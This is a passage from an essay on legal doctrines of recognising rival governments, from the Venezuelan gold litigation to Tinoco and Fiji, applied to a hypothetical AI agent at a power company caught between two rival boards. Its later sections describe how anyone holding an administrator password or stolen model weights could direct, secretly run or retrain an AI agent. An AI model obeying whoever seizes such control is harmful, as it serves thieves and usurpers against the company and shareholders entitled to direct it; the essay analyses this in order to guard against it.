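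The Court of Appeal looked instead at the date of the appointments. Britain had recognised Guaidó from February 4, 2019 to January 5, 2023, and he had appointed the board within that period, so the end of recognition did not undo the appointments. *Should the Judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be Recognised* (Prager, 2023) quotes the court's conclusion that it could not give effect to conflicting foreign judgments "whenever given".

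The board therefore outlasted the presidency of the man who appointed it. But from January 2023 Britain recognised neither man, so it was still unclear who could speak for Venezuela, and the case went back to the Commercial Court again. Claypoole and colleagues expected that unless Britain issued a new statement, the judge would have to examine who was actually governing.

The opposition pursued its claim to foreign assets through what remained of the Assembly elected in 2015, led by Dinorah Figuera. In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez took power as acting president. Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026) reported in March that Britain had still not formally recognized her. That August her government and the opposition agreed to seek the gold jointly, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold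 worth €4bn* (2026).

### American practice

American courts also follow the president's decision about which foreign government to recognise. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that the Constitution gives the president the exclusive power to make that decision.

*Guaranty Trust v. United States* (1938) concerned roughly $5 million that Russia held in a New York bank when the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917. In 1918 the bank told the representatives of the overthrown Provisional Government that it was keeping the money to offset its losses in Russia. The United States continued to recognise those representatives until 1933, when it recognised the Soviet Union. The Soviet government then transferred its claim to the United States, which sued the bank in 1934.

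The bank replied that the six-year time limit had expired. The American government argued that the limit could not have started running against the Soviets before 1933, because no American court would have heard them until then. The Supreme Court sided with the bank. It held that the claim belonged to the Russian state, whose recognised representatives had known of the bank's refusal since 1918 and could have sued. Recognising the Soviets did not undo earlier dealings in America with the representatives whom Washington had recognised at the time. Russia therefore lost the claim because people whom its actual rulers did not control had failed to sue.

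In February 1988 President Eric Arturo Delvalle of Panama tried to dismiss General Manuel Noriega, who controlled the army and the streets. Panama's legislature removed Delvalle the next day and he went into hiding, but Washington still recognised him as president. His ambassador sued American banks, and federal judges in New York and Florida ordered them not to release Panama's deposits to Noriega's side. Because Washington recognised Delvalle, the judges did not need to ask who was running Panama.

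*Jiménez v. Palacios* (2019) is the closest of these cases to the power company's. Guaidó had appointed a new board for PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and that board replaced the directors of its American subsidiaries, including the refiner Citgo. Maduro's side challenged the change in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which usually settles disputes over who sits on a board by examining the votes and the company's rules. This time the court took the American president's recognition of Guaidó as conclusive, treated his appointments to PDVSA as acts of state that it could not question, and ruled for his directors. The power company dispute doesn't depend on who is president of a foreign country, so a Delaware judge would decide between Boards A and B by examining the vote.

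The executive can recognise a new leader and still leave open who may represent the state in court. In March 2026 the American government told a federal court in New York that it now recognised Rodríguez as Venezuela's "sole Head of State". In the same filing, it declined to say which lawyers could represent Venezuela's state-owned companies (Yapur and Itriago, *Delcy Rodríguez recognized as 'sole' Venezuela leader by US in court*). The two sides' lawyers then jointly asked for 45 days to settle who would represent the country, and the judge agreed (MercoPress, 2026). In June the mining company Crystallex, a creditor, was still asking an appeals court to make Venezuela's lawyers prove their authority (Law360, *Crystallex International Corp v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela*).

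The power company could face the same problem with its officers. If an outside authority certified Board B, the agent would know which board to obey, but not yet whether the treasurer Board A had appointed could still approve fuel payments.

### Is deference justified?

The argument for the one voice principle has two premises. The first is that one body should decide, because courts and the executive could contradict each other if they answered separately. The second is that the executive has the relevant knowledge or competence. Courts should therefore accept the executive's answer.

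The first premise holds within Britain, where a bank does not have to worry that a court will treat one person as president while the government certifies another. But a single decider in London does not prevent a conflict with the highest court in Caracas, which had ruled for Maduro. Nor did the principle make Britain's own behaviour consistent, since the government recognised Guaidó but sent its ambassador to Maduro. The premise supports having one decider but does not explain why it should be the executive, since a coin toss would also prevent contradictory rulings if everyone agreed to accept it.

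The second premise has to supply that reason, and it is ambiguous. The executive certainly knows whom it has recognised, but it may not know who is entitled to govern or who is actually governing. Embassies and intelligence services give it better information than a judge has about who controls a foreign capital. Its advantage is less clear on who is constitutionally entitled to govern. A British minister justified recognising Guaidó partly by saying that the Assembly had acted consistently with Venezuela's constitution. Interpreting constitutions is a judge's job, although British judges have no special knowledge of Venezuela's.

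The principle applies even if the executive is poorly informed. According to the Foreign Office, a court should not ask whether the certificate accurately reflects who holds power abroad or what the foreign constitution provides. The lawyers quoted a 1947 judgment that an unambiguous conclusion binds the court even if it does not follow from the reasons given for it. The executive's authority comes from its constitutional role of choosing whom Britain deals with, and a court that chose differently would be conducting its own foreign policy.

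That makes a good case for deference on questions such as whether a foreign ruler is immune from being sued. Deference is less obviously right when a bank needs to know whose signature to accept. The bank is usually asking who can lawfully act for the customer, and a government's choice of diplomatic partner does not answer that. The best reply is that the legal and diplomatic questions are inseparable when the bank holds $1.95 billion of national gold reserves, because handing the gold to a president's rival is a foreign policy act whoever orders it. That reply does not apply to a power company, because a judge who decides between two boards of directors does not interfere with anyone's diplomacy.

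### Interests, silence and lack of control

An authority that recognises a claimant can have interests of its own. The campaign group Progressive International (2023) quotes the diary of Alan Duncan, then a Foreign Office minister, about a telephone call with the governor of the Bank of England on Venezuela's gold. The call took place ten days before Britain recognised Guaidó. Duncan wrote that the decision about the gold was the Bank's, but that the governor needed "a measure of political air cover", and he promised a robust letter about the doubts over Maduro's legitimacy. The diary shows that ministers were thinking about the gold before they recognised Guaidó, but not that they recognised him because of it. A court could not have examined their reasons, because under the one voice principle courts do not inquire into the reasons for a certificate.

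American policy on Citgo raises a similar suspicion. On September 10, 2026, Padgett (2026), in *Venezuela ends opposition oversight of its US-based national oil subsidiary Citgo*, called the end of that oversight a sign that President Trump cared more about Venezuela's oil than its democracy. Days later, according to Mason (2026), in *Venezuela*, the US Treasury blocked Rodríguez from replacing the Citgo board that the opposition had appointed. Washington had recognised her as the only person who could act for Venezuela, but stopped her from acting on the country's largest foreign asset. Sanctions law gave the Treasury that power, and it may have had good reasons to use it. But a claimant is in a weaker position than the word "sole" suggests if its recogniser can veto its decisions.

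Recognition can also affect people who have no part in the dispute. Three Americans once imprisoned in Venezuela sued Rodríguez and other officials over alleged torture. In July 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to grant her immunity, citing the State Department's recognition of her as head of state (Briceño, 2026).

An outside authority may also decline to choose between claimants. Britain announced in 1980 that it would no longer normally recognise governments, and the Guaidó statement was an exception. When there is no certificate, English judges have to decide for themselves whether a body is in fact a government. Outsiders often have good reason not to take sides, and an AI agent that obeyed only a certified board would have no rule to follow if nobody was willing to certify one.

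Finally, the recognised claimant may control very little. Guaidó's board could give orders about gold in London, but it did not run the central bank in Caracas. A certified Board B whose members could not get into the building would be in a similar position. It could tell the agent not to send the $25 million, but might not be able to find out how much coal was left at the plants.

An outside authority can have good reason to recognise a claimant who lacks control. In 1988, American courts kept Panama's money from Noriega because the executive did not accept that control gave him a right to it. If control were enough, anyone who seized a company's passwords would be entitled to its bank account. But the outside authority should expect to need the cooperation of whoever does have control, as Britain did when it kept its embassy open.

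### Who could certify Board A or Board B

**A court** is the best candidate. It can examine the share register, hear both boards and decide whether the vote was valid, and its order binds them. Its ruling also goes further than recognition in the Foreign Office's sense, because it decides who is entitled to the position, not just whom the court will deal with. The drawback is delay. The London litigation began in May 2019, and four years later the Court of Appeal sent the case back for further decisions. A dispute about one shareholder vote should be much quicker, and judges can make temporary orders within days. Even so, the court may not rule by Friday, when the payroll is due.

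**A regulator** could act sooner. An energy regulator might announce which board it will deal with over the company's licence. This is the nearest equivalent to diplomatic recognition, and has the same weakness. The regulator may choose the board that seems more likely to keep the power stations running, which is a sensible reason to let that board order fuel but weak evidence that it won the vote. An official register of directors looks more neutral, but its entry may only repeat Board A's own claim if the registrar relies on what companies file and A has the company's filing password.

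**The developer** controls the model, so it could enforce its choice immediately by instructing the model to obey one board. But it is badly placed to choose, because it has a commercial relationship with whichever board pays the bill. If it regularly chose between its customers' rival boards, factions that had lost a vote would also press it to recognise them instead. It would be safer for the developer to confirm that a court order was genuine and pass it on to the agent.

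Whoever certifies a board should state when that board took office. The 2023 ruling and *Guaranty Trust* both depended on who was recognised when the relevant events took place. If a court declares that Board B took office on Monday at 6 p.m., the agent can accept the fuel orders that Board A gave on Monday morning and review those from Tuesday. Without a date, it might treat all of A's past orders as suspect or continue to honour orders that A gave after its removal.

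A certifier may be a party to the dispute. In the plainest case, Board A certifies itself, which adds nothing to its claim. A less obvious case is a certificate from an election committee whose members A appointed. The Venezuelan tribunal faced a similar objection. Prager recounts that the outgoing Assembly appointed a substantial number of the tribunal's judges in late 2015, just before the opposition took its seats, and that the tribunal later declared the new Assembly's decisions void.

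English law treats such doubts unevenly. Cockerill was willing to examine whether the Venezuelan proceedings had been fair, but no English judge may ask whether the Foreign Office has a stake in what it certifies. In *Duff*, the British government certified that a ruler was independent even though he had promised to follow its adviser. Courts accept such certificates because the constitution leaves decisions about recognition to the executive, whatever its motives. An AI agent has no such reason to accept a certificate from a regulator or developer.

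The agent should therefore stop treating a certificate as conclusive if the certifier is one of the claimants, owes its position to one, or stands to gain from the outcome. The certificate could still count as evidence, which is how Lord Sumner regarded the minister's letter in 1924. The courts did not adopt his view, but it suits a company better than Finlay's does, because nothing an outsider says about a shareholder vote changes its result. If the developer certifies Board A in the same week that A renews its contract for the agent, the certificate is very weak evidence about the vote. A signed count from an independent scrutineer, with 58% of the shares cast for removal, would be much stronger, even though the scrutineer has no power to recognise anyone.

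## Effective control

A party has effective control when it holds power over what is governed and seems likely to keep it, however it got that power. A court that uses this test looks at who is running a country rather than who ought to be. Before 1980, the British government also relied largely on this test to decide which governments to recognise.

Effective control depends first on how much of the territory and its administration the claimant runs. The claimant must also be independent, holding power by its own strength and not because a foreign army keeps it there. Its control must be stable enough to last, and the governed must obey it. In the litigation over Venezuela's gold, according to the UK Supreme Court, the Guaidó Board accepted that Maduro had some control of the country but denied that he had "the habitual obedience of the bulk of the population" with a reasonable expectation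 of permanence. The court did not need to decide whether he did, because the UK government had certified that it recognised Guaidó as interim president.

### What Britain looked for

In March 1951 the Foreign Secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Parliament that Britain would recognise a new regime as the de facto government if it had effective control over most of the state's territory and seemed likely to keep it. To be recognised as the de jure government, the regime also had to be firmly established, so "de jure" here meant more securely in power. Lord Justice Males used the term differently in 2020, for the person who ought to hold power. Guaidó would have struggled to meet Morrison's conditions. Morrison added that recognition should not depend on whether Britain approved of the regime.

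On April 28, 1980, Lord Carrington, then Foreign Secretary, announced that Britain would stop recognising governments and recognise only states. The public had taken recognition as approval, and calling it a neutral formality did not help when a regime had abused human rights or seized power violently. Britain would still decide how to deal with such regimes by asking whether they were "able of themselves to exercise effective control" of the territory and seemed likely to keep that control. The words "of themselves" meant that a regime had to be independent. A month later another minister, Ian Gilmour, said that outsiders would have to infer Britain's view of a regime from how Britain dealt with it, especially whether it did so as one government with another.

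Many countries already had a similar policy. The best-known version is the Estrada doctrine, named after Genaro Estrada, the Mexican foreign minister who announced it in 1930. Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit but would not declare whether a foreign government was lawful, because Estrada considered doing so an insult to the other country's sovereignty. The doctrine does not require a government to have control, but in practice it favours whoever does, because an embassy has to deal with the people who run the capital.

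Britain has made exceptions besides Guaidó. On July 27, 2011, it withdrew recognition from Muammar Gaddafi's government and recognised the rebel National Transitional Council as the "sole governmental authority in Libya", although Gaddafi still held Tripoli.

### Tinoco's Costa Rica

The classic decision on effective control is an arbitration from 1923. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, which he won with about 61,000 votes to another candidate's 259, and introduced a new constitution. He governed for two years without serious resistance, but his support collapsed in 1919. He left the country in August, and his government fell in September.

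In August 1920 the restored government enacted a law that annulled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco, as well as some of the currency he had issued. Britain objected on behalf of two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in the annulled notes, and an oil company had a concession to explore half the country. The two governments agreed to submit the dispute to William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States. His award appears in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923).

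Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never led a real government because he took power in breach of the constitution. Taft replied that under this test no revolution could produce a government, since revolutions break constitutions by definition. He asked instead whether Tinoco had established himself so that everyone within his reach recognised his control and no rival claimed to govern. The evidence that he had was strong. Courts sat, the legislature passed laws, and no other government asserted power in the country. Even the official committee that called for Tinoco's indictment had conceded that, "sad to relate, the country applauded" his election. The state of Costa Rica had continued throughout, so its later governments inherited the obligations he had validly incurred.

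Costa Rica also pointed out that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognise Tinoco, though twenty other states had done so. Taft agreed that a refusal is usually good evidence that a regime lacks control. But the United States had refused because Tinoco took power illegally, and its wartime allies had probably followed its lead, so their refusal was little evidence of whether he was running the country. The same caution applies to any outsider's verdict on a claimant. If a regulator refuses to deal with a board because of how it behaved at a shareholder meeting, the refusal is no evidence about who is operating the power stations.

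Taft held that Britain could rely on a government it had refused to recognise. The refusal was evidence against Britain's case but did not bar it. The restored government had not changed its position in reliance on the refusal, so Britain's reversal was not unfair to it.

Britain won on the general principle but lost most of what it asked for. In July 1919, Tinoco's government deposited a million colones of irregular banknotes with the Royal Bank, where people knew he was about to leave, and drew on the account. Taft traced $200,000 through the books. Half went to Tinoco for "expenses of representation" on his upcoming trip abroad. The other half went to his brother, José Joaquín, as four years' salary and expenses for a post as minister to Italy that he could not expect to keep. Taft called payment so far in advance "a most unusual and absurd course of business".

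The bank might have had the benefit of the doubt if it had been paying ordinary cheques in the usual way. Instead, it had to show that it had supplied money for the government's legitimate use, and it could not, because it knew the money would support the Tinocos in exile. The bank still received a $100,000 mortgage in exchange for the notes. José Joaquín's widow had given Costa Rica the mortgage to settle its claim against his estate after he died in the disturbances that August, and Taft held that Costa Rica could not disown the payment and also keep the mortgage.

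The oil concession failed for a different reason. It limited the company's taxes, and under Tinoco's own constitution only the two chambers of the legislature, sitting together, could approve such terms. The lower chamber had approved the concession alone. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company on the same ground. His control let him bind Costa Rica, but only for the country's purposes and within the rules he had made.

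### A cargo of rice

Carrington's announcement left English judges without a certificate in most cases. In *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A. and Others* (1992), Mr Justice Hobhouse of the Queen's Bench Division worked out what they should do instead.

In January 1991 Somalia bought a cargo of rice for delivery to Mogadishu. An uprising had just overthrown President Siad Barre, and the fighting that followed made it impossible to unload the ship. The shipowners asked the court in London what to do. The rice was sold, and about $2.35 million went into the court's account. Everyone agreed that the money belonged to Somalia, but it was unclear who could collect it.

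Lawyers for an interim government asked for the money. A conference in Djibouti in July 1991, attended by many foreign governments, had named Ali Mahdi Mohammed provisional president. Six Somali groups had signed the agreement, but the group trying to set up a separate state in the northwest had refused to attend. Mahdi's prime minister was working from a hotel in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers said the country urgently needed the money to fight famine, and after a hearing of about twenty minutes a judge ordered the court to pay them $2 million unless someone showed why it should not. Fatuma Isaak Bihi, whom Barre's government had appointed ambassador to the United Nations, objected. Hobhouse held that she had no right to represent Somalia either, but her objection gave him reason to reconsider the payment.

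Some scholars thought that judges should still follow the Foreign Office by inferring recognition from its dealings. Hobhouse considered this unworkable. Judges now had to make their own findings, with the Foreign Office's letters as part of the evidence. He listed the relevant factors:

1. Whether the claimant is the constitutional government of the state.
2. The degree, nature and stability of the administrative control that it exercises, of itself, over the territory.
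3. Whether the British government deals with it, and in what way.
4. In marginal cases, how widely other states recognise it as the government.

The interim government failed on the first three. The Djibouti agreement was not constitutional, so it could not make Mahdi the lawful successor to Barre. Rival factions were fighting over the capital, and the interim government administered nothing. The Foreign Office was in contact with every faction but treated none as a government. The UN Secretary-General had addressed Mahdi as interim president, but Hobhouse held that recognition abroad could not make up for an almost total lack of control at home. The law publisher ICLR records that a later court approved his statement.

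Hobhouse also distinguished a constitutional government that loses control, which may keep its status for a time, from an insurgent, which has to gain control before it counts as a government. Control is therefore only part of the English test, and its importance depends on whether the claimant is an incumbent or a newcomer.

A court that looks for effective control may find that nobody has it. In this case the money stayed in court, which protected it from people who had no right to it but also meant that nobody could spend it on food during a famine.

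*Sierra Leone Telecommunications Co. Ltd. -v- Barclays Bank plc* (1998), a case summary by the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, describes a dispute over a company's bank account in England. Sierra Leone's government owned the company, whose rules provided for eight directors appointed by "the Government of Sierra Leone". Four people could sign for the account. After a coup, the junta appointed a new board and tried to cancel the signatories' authority. The court applied Hobhouse's factors and held that the junta was not the government, so the signatories could still instruct the bank.

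### Judges who work under the new rulers

A judge ruling on a coup in their own country has to decide whether the constitution that created the court is still in force, and the new rulers may dismiss judges who rule against them. An English judge ruling on a foreign coup faces neither problem.

Some judges have relied on the Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who argued that every legal rule takes its validity from a higher one. A parking fine is valid because of a local regulation, the regulation because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. Nothing in the legal system stands above the constitution, so lawyers have to presuppose a basic norm, or Grundnorm, that people ought to obey it. They have reason to do so only while people by and large obey it. If a revolution succeeds and the population follows the new rulers, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm and treat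 the new constitution as valid. If the revolution fails, the revolutionaries' acts are treason. Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistans Application of Kelsens Grundnorm*, notes that because Kelsen separated law from morality, his theory allows no value judgement on how the new order came about.

In October 1958 Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, annulled the constitution, dismissed the government and imposed martial law. *Unconstitutional Legality* (Peftinas, 2025) recounts that the Supreme Court heard *State v Dosso* six days later. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir applied Hans Kelsen's legal theory and held that the essential condition for annulling a constitution was "the efficacy of the change". The coup had succeeded, so Mirza's orders were now the law. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and sent him into exile the day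 after the judgment.

Munir misjudged how secure Mirza was, and nobody could have judged it reliably so soon after the coup. Kelsen's theory explains why lawyers eventually treat a successful revolution as law, but a judge can't use it to tell early on whether one has succeeded. Pakistan's Supreme Court reversed *Dosso* in 1972. The article *On the Disruption of Post-colonial Constitutional Order* (2017) argues that courts relying on Kelsen struggle to defend their decisions.

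Peftinas describes a doctrine of "successful" revolution in the case law and a later one of "acclaimed" revolution, which requires the people to accept the change. In a Grenadian case reported in 1986, the appeal judge Haynes set four conditions for a revolutionary government to become lawful. It had to be firmly established, with no rival; people had to obey it; they had to obey out of acceptance rather than fear; and it could not appear oppressive and undemocratic. The chief justice of Lesotho later required a new regime to prove only that it was firmly established and generally obeyed. He upheld that government, which fell to another coup in 1990.

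### Fiji's stricter test

On May 19, 2000, an armed group led by George Speight stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister hostage. Ten days later the military commander, Commodore Bainimarama, took power and declared the 1997 constitution abolished. The military installed an interim civilian government in July. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had lost his home in the aftermath, asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force, and the court did. The interim government appealed, which meant asking judges to rule on its legality. The Court of Appeal of Fiji ruled on the question in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001).

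The judges accepted that Bainimarama could do what was necessary to free the hostages and restore order, even if the constitution did not provide for it. But an emergency could not justify abolishing the constitution permanently. The interim government therefore had to show that it had successfully replaced the old legal order. The judges worried that Kelsen's ideas "might too readily reward a usurper", and they set a demanding test:

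- The regime has to prove its case, and to a high standard.
- It must be established administratively and have no rival. A rival does not need an army, and the judges counted an elected government that was willing to return to office.
- People must be obeying the regime because they accept it, not because they are afraid.
- More time in power makes acceptance more likely, and elections are powerful evidence of it.
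- The court judges all this as things stand at the time of the hearing.

The interim government's evidence came almost entirely from officials, who testified that the administration was working normally. The judges gave this little weight. Tax and land registry staff had kept working throughout the coup because they knew their jobs well enough to do them without a minister's direction. Most citizens had also carried on, but the judges would not treat passive compliance as consent when the regime restricted protest. The regime had cancelled the permit for a peace rally, and the Public Service Commission had told civil servants not to wear blue in support of a return to democracy. Prasad's side filed five volumes of statements from unions, religious bodies and other groups. A member of the ousted coalition testified that the coalition still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of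 the lower house.

The court ruled that Fiji's interim government, after about seven months in power, had not proved that the people accepted it, so the 1997 constitution was still the law. Dziedzic (2019), in *Symposium*, writes that the government largely accepted the ruling. The judges noted that new regimes that lose in court have often cut back the courts' powers. Judges may therefore be afraid to rule against a coup, which makes a judgment in its favour weak evidence that the public has accepted it. The Fijian ruling also did not prevent another coup, which Bainimarama himself led in 2006.

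### Does the test reward seizure?

One advantage of effective control is that outsiders can observe it. They can see whose orders the police follow and who collects the taxes without having to interpret a foreign constitution. It is also practical, because people need someone to run the courts, register births and pay pensions. If outsiders refuse to deal with the only authority that does these things, the population suffers for a seizure of power that it may have opposed. In Costa Rica in 1918, for example, Tinoco's government was the only one outsiders could do business with.

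The main objection is that the test rewards people who seize power. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*, the Rhodesian judge Fieldsend warned that "nothing can encourage instability more" than for revolutionaries to know that the judges will support them if they win. In the same case, the Privy Council in London later refused to treat Rhodesia's breakaway government as lawful while Britain was still trying to regain control.

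Defenders of the test reply that control must be stable and that the governed must acquiesce in it. A usurper who must outlast every rival and win the population's acceptance gains much less from a surprise attack on the palace. This answers *Dosso* well, but it gives up some of the test's first advantage, which is that anyone can see who holds the palace. Willing acceptance takes a long time to establish and depends on evidence that a repressive regime will try to suppress. The test also still rewards a usurper who stays in power long enough. Four years after a coup in the Seychelles, a court held that the regime had become lawful and that its decrees had been valid from the start.

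Control is therefore good evidence of who can keep services running today, but much weaker evidence of who is entitled to govern. The evidence of entitlement grows stronger with time only if people were free to object.

### When control takes one password

A general who captures the presidential palace still needs thousands of clerks, police officers and taxpayers to obey him. Any of them might refuse, so a functioning government has usually won at least some cooperation. Controlling an AI agent doesn't require most of these people. Anyone who has the administrator password or controls the servers it runs on can direct it within seconds. Someone who copies the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, can run it elsewhere without the developer's permission.

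The agent's obedience is no evidence of acquiescence. Its operator set it up to obey whoever holds the password, so it would obey a thief just as readily. A controller might even be able to retrain it to favor their side. Fiji's judges gave little weight to the fact that tax officials kept working through the coup, and an agent's continued operation deserves even less weight.

Stability is also easy to obtain, since a thief could run a stolen model in secret for years without being challenged. And unlike a capital city, which only one government can run at a time, a model can be copied, so two groups could each have full control of a complete copy. The test would not show which of them was entitled to instruct the AI.

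A substitute for acquiescence has to come from people who are free to refuse. At a company, these include the shareholders, staff, auditors, banks and suppliers. If the auditors sign the accounts, the bank renews its loans and the shareholders re-elect the board at a properly run meeting, they have accepted the board's authority in a way that software cannot. Their silence should count only if they knew about the change and could object through a channel that the board did not control. For example, an empty inbox is not evidence of acceptance if Board A has told the agent to discard Board B's emails.

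Stability should be measured from when those people learn who has taken control, not from when the new controller first logs in. One full cycle of annual meetings would be a sensible minimum for treating a board as established, because the shareholders would have had a chance to vote it out. The party with the passwords should have to prove all this, as the interim government had to in Fiji. Because that party is best able both to produce the records and to tamper with them, its proof should include evidence from outside its systems.

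The independence criterion also needs adjusting. Almost every company depends on a cloud provider that could suspend its account, so that dependence alone should not count against a board. But if a board remains in control only because the provider has ignored a valid request to lock it out, the board resembles a regime that a foreign army keeps in place.

### Board A's position

Board A would win at once under the crude version of the test in *Dosso*, because it has the administrator credentials and the agent carries out its orders. It would fail the Fijian version because a rival is ready to take over, only days have passed since the vote, and no independent party has accepted its continued rule.

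That failure does not show that A should lose, because A may not be a usurper. Everyone accepted it as the company's board before the vote. If the vote was invalid, A is still the lawful board and does not have to prove effective control, just as a constitutional government, in Hobhouse's account, could lose control for a time and keep its status. If the vote was valid, B became the board under the company's own rules and does not need to get the passwords first. Control cannot settle the dispute this week, because the answer depends on whether the vote was valid.

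Effective control could matter later. Suppose A ran the company for three years while B's members knew, were free to sue and did nothing, and the shareholders twice re-elected A in fair votes. An agent would then have good reason to treat A as the board, even if A had lost the original vote. Most of that reason would come from the two elections, and very little from A's control of the passwords.

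The $25 million transfer would be doubtful even if A's control were secure. The Royal Bank lost because it knew that the money was for the Tinocos' own use and that the regime was about to fall. The agent knows that B disputes A's position and that A wants to send most of the company's cash abroad, but it does not yet know why, so it should ask what the money is for. A payment for turbines under a signed contract is very different from a transfer to an account whose owner A will not name.

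The agent should also check A's own rules, as Taft checked Tinoco's constitution. If A's treasury policy requires two directors to sign any transfer above $10 million and only one has signed, the agent can refuse the transfer without deciding which board is legitimate.

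## Legitimacy

A claimant has legitimacy if it holds power by right. Outsiders can observe control more directly than legitimacy, a word people use in at least four senses.

In the narrowest sense, legitimacy means lawful origin, which a claimant has if it gained its post under the body's own rules. For example, a president wins the election the constitution prescribes, or shareholders elect a board at a properly called meeting. Lawful origin is fairly easy to check, but its value depends on how good the rules are. Tinoco governed Costa Rica under a constitution he had introduced himself, and South Africa's apartheid governments held office lawfully under rules that denied most of the population a vote.

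Legitimacy can also mean the consent of the governed, which people usually give by voting. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses a looser version, a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holder exercises it rightfully. People can hold this belief without having consented, since a ruler who controls the newspapers may persuade most of them of his right to rule without giving them a choice. At a company, it is also unclear who the governed are. Shareholders elect the board, but staff and customers live with its decisions and usually have no vote.

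Other people call a government illegitimate because of what it does in office, such as torturing opponents or stealing public money. They mean it lacks just conduct, which is easy to confuse with competence. Abiri cites social media companies as a warning. They let far more people publish and organise than before, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for everyone's speech. If Board A had halved the number of power cuts, the shareholders would have had good reason to keep it, but its record would not cancel a vote to remove it.

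Finally, legitimacy can mean acceptance by others, such as foreign governments, banks or suppliers. They may accept a claimant because it won an election or because they want its oil.

Most settled governments have some legal basis, outside recognition and popular support, so the ambiguity of the word "legitimacy" rarely matters until there is a dispute. Juan Guaidó had Britain's recognition and a constitutional argument for his claim to Venezuela's presidency, but no Venezuelan had voted for him as president.

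### Raz on authority and obedience

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave one of the best-known accounts of the difference between de facto and legitimate authority. A de facto authority claims the right to give orders and is largely obeyed. A successful usurper meets that description but lacks legitimate authority, which requires that people actually have reason to follow the orders.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz proposed a test for legitimate authority called the normal justification thesis. For example, a patient with a new prescription already has good reason to take a safe dose, and the pharmacist knows better what dose is safe. The patient will therefore probably do better by following the pharmacist's instructions than by working out the dose alone, and this gives the pharmacist authority over the dose. Raz added that the instruction should replace the patient's own calculation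 rather than be weighed alongside it, because a patient who kept adjusting the dose would lose the benefit of the pharmacist's knowledge. The pharmacist's authority extends only as far as that knowledge.

On this account, the number of people who obey Board A does not show that they ought to. Staff may obey only because they fear losing their jobs.

The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objected in 2003 that Raz's test is based on the results of obeying and leaves out how the ruler got the job. Suppose Board A knows the power stations better than Board B and buys fuel more cheaply. The staff would serve the company better by following A, so the test seems to favour A even if the shareholders have dismissed it. The shareholders would still have a complaint, even with the savings on fuel, because the choice of directors was theirs.

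Raz could reply that he limited the test to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, and that choosing a board may not be one of them. He could also reply that the staff already have a reason to respect the shareholders' rights, so they would not do better overall by following a board that had violated those rights. The second reply seems right, but it makes Raz's test depend on who had the right to appoint the board and whether they used it, which is what A and B disagree about. The test explains why legitimacy matters more than obedience, but applying it here still requires examining the vote.

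### Rules against seizing power

Diplomats tried to make lawful origin a condition of recognition long before Raz wrote. In 1907 the Ecuadorian diplomat Carlos Tobar proposed that the American republics refuse to recognise governments that came to power by unconstitutional revolution. The Tobar doctrine was meant to discourage coups by making them less rewarding. Five Central American states adopted a version of it in a treaty that year, agreeing to withhold recognition until freely elected representatives had reorganised the country constitutionally. A second treaty in 1923 also denied recognition to governments led by coup leaders or their close relatives, even if they later won an election.

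The policy failed in El Salvador. Soldiers overthrew the president in December 1931, and the vice-president, General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, took over. The United States and the neighbouring governments refused to recognise him, but he stayed in power. The United States gave in and recognised him in January 1934, and he ruled for another ten years. Refusing recognition had little effect on a ruler who already controlled the army and the tax revenue. Estrada's doctrine of 1930 was partly a reaction against this kind of outside judgement.

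African governments later adopted a similar rule with a stronger penalty. Under the African Union's founding treaty, a government that takes power unconstitutionally may not take part in the Union's activities. A 2000 declaration by the Union's predecessor lists four kinds of unconstitutional change: a military coup against an elected government, a takeover by mercenaries, a takeover by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election. A charter the Union adopted in 2007 adds changing the constitution in a way that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. The charter also bars anyone who carries out an unconstitutional change of government from standing in the election that restores democracy.

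The last two items on the combined list matter because they apply to people who already hold office. A properly elected president can later become a usurper, and so can a board that ignores a valid vote to remove it.

The African Union has applied its rule against coups unevenly. It suspended Egypt in July 2013, after the army removed the elected president, but readmitted it the next year after the general who had led the coup, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, won the presidency. Egypt had not ratified the charter that would have barred him from running. When Chad's president died in April 2021, soldiers installed his son, although the constitution required the speaker of parliament to take over. The Union did not suspend Chad. Such exceptions weaken the deterrent because officers planning a coup can hope that the Union will make an exception for them too.

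States also have a duty under international law not to recognise certain seizures of power, whatever their usual policy. The duty applies to situations that a state creates by seriously breaking the most basic rules of international law, including the ban on conquest. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and set up a short-lived puppet government. On August 6 the UN Security Council called on states to protect the assets of Kuwait's legitimate government. Iraq announced on August 8 that it had annexed the country, and the next day the Council unanimously declared the annexation null and void. It called on all states not to recognise the annexation and to avoid any dealings that others might take as indirect recognition.

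Although Iraq had effective control of Kuwait and the emir was in exile in Saudi Arabia, states still had to treat the emir's government as Kuwait's. A bank that paid Kuwaiti money to Baghdad would have been helping the invader. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out in February 1991, so we don't know how well the policy would have held up after twenty years.

An ordinary coup does not trigger this duty, because international law does not generally forbid people from overthrowing their own government. At the power company, the nearest equivalent to a case that does trigger it would be a criminal gang that stole the administrator password and claimed to be the board. Outsiders should not deal with the gang, however completely it controlled the agent. Board A is different because everyone agrees it was once the rightful board. An outsider who treated it like the gang would be assuming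 that the vote was valid.

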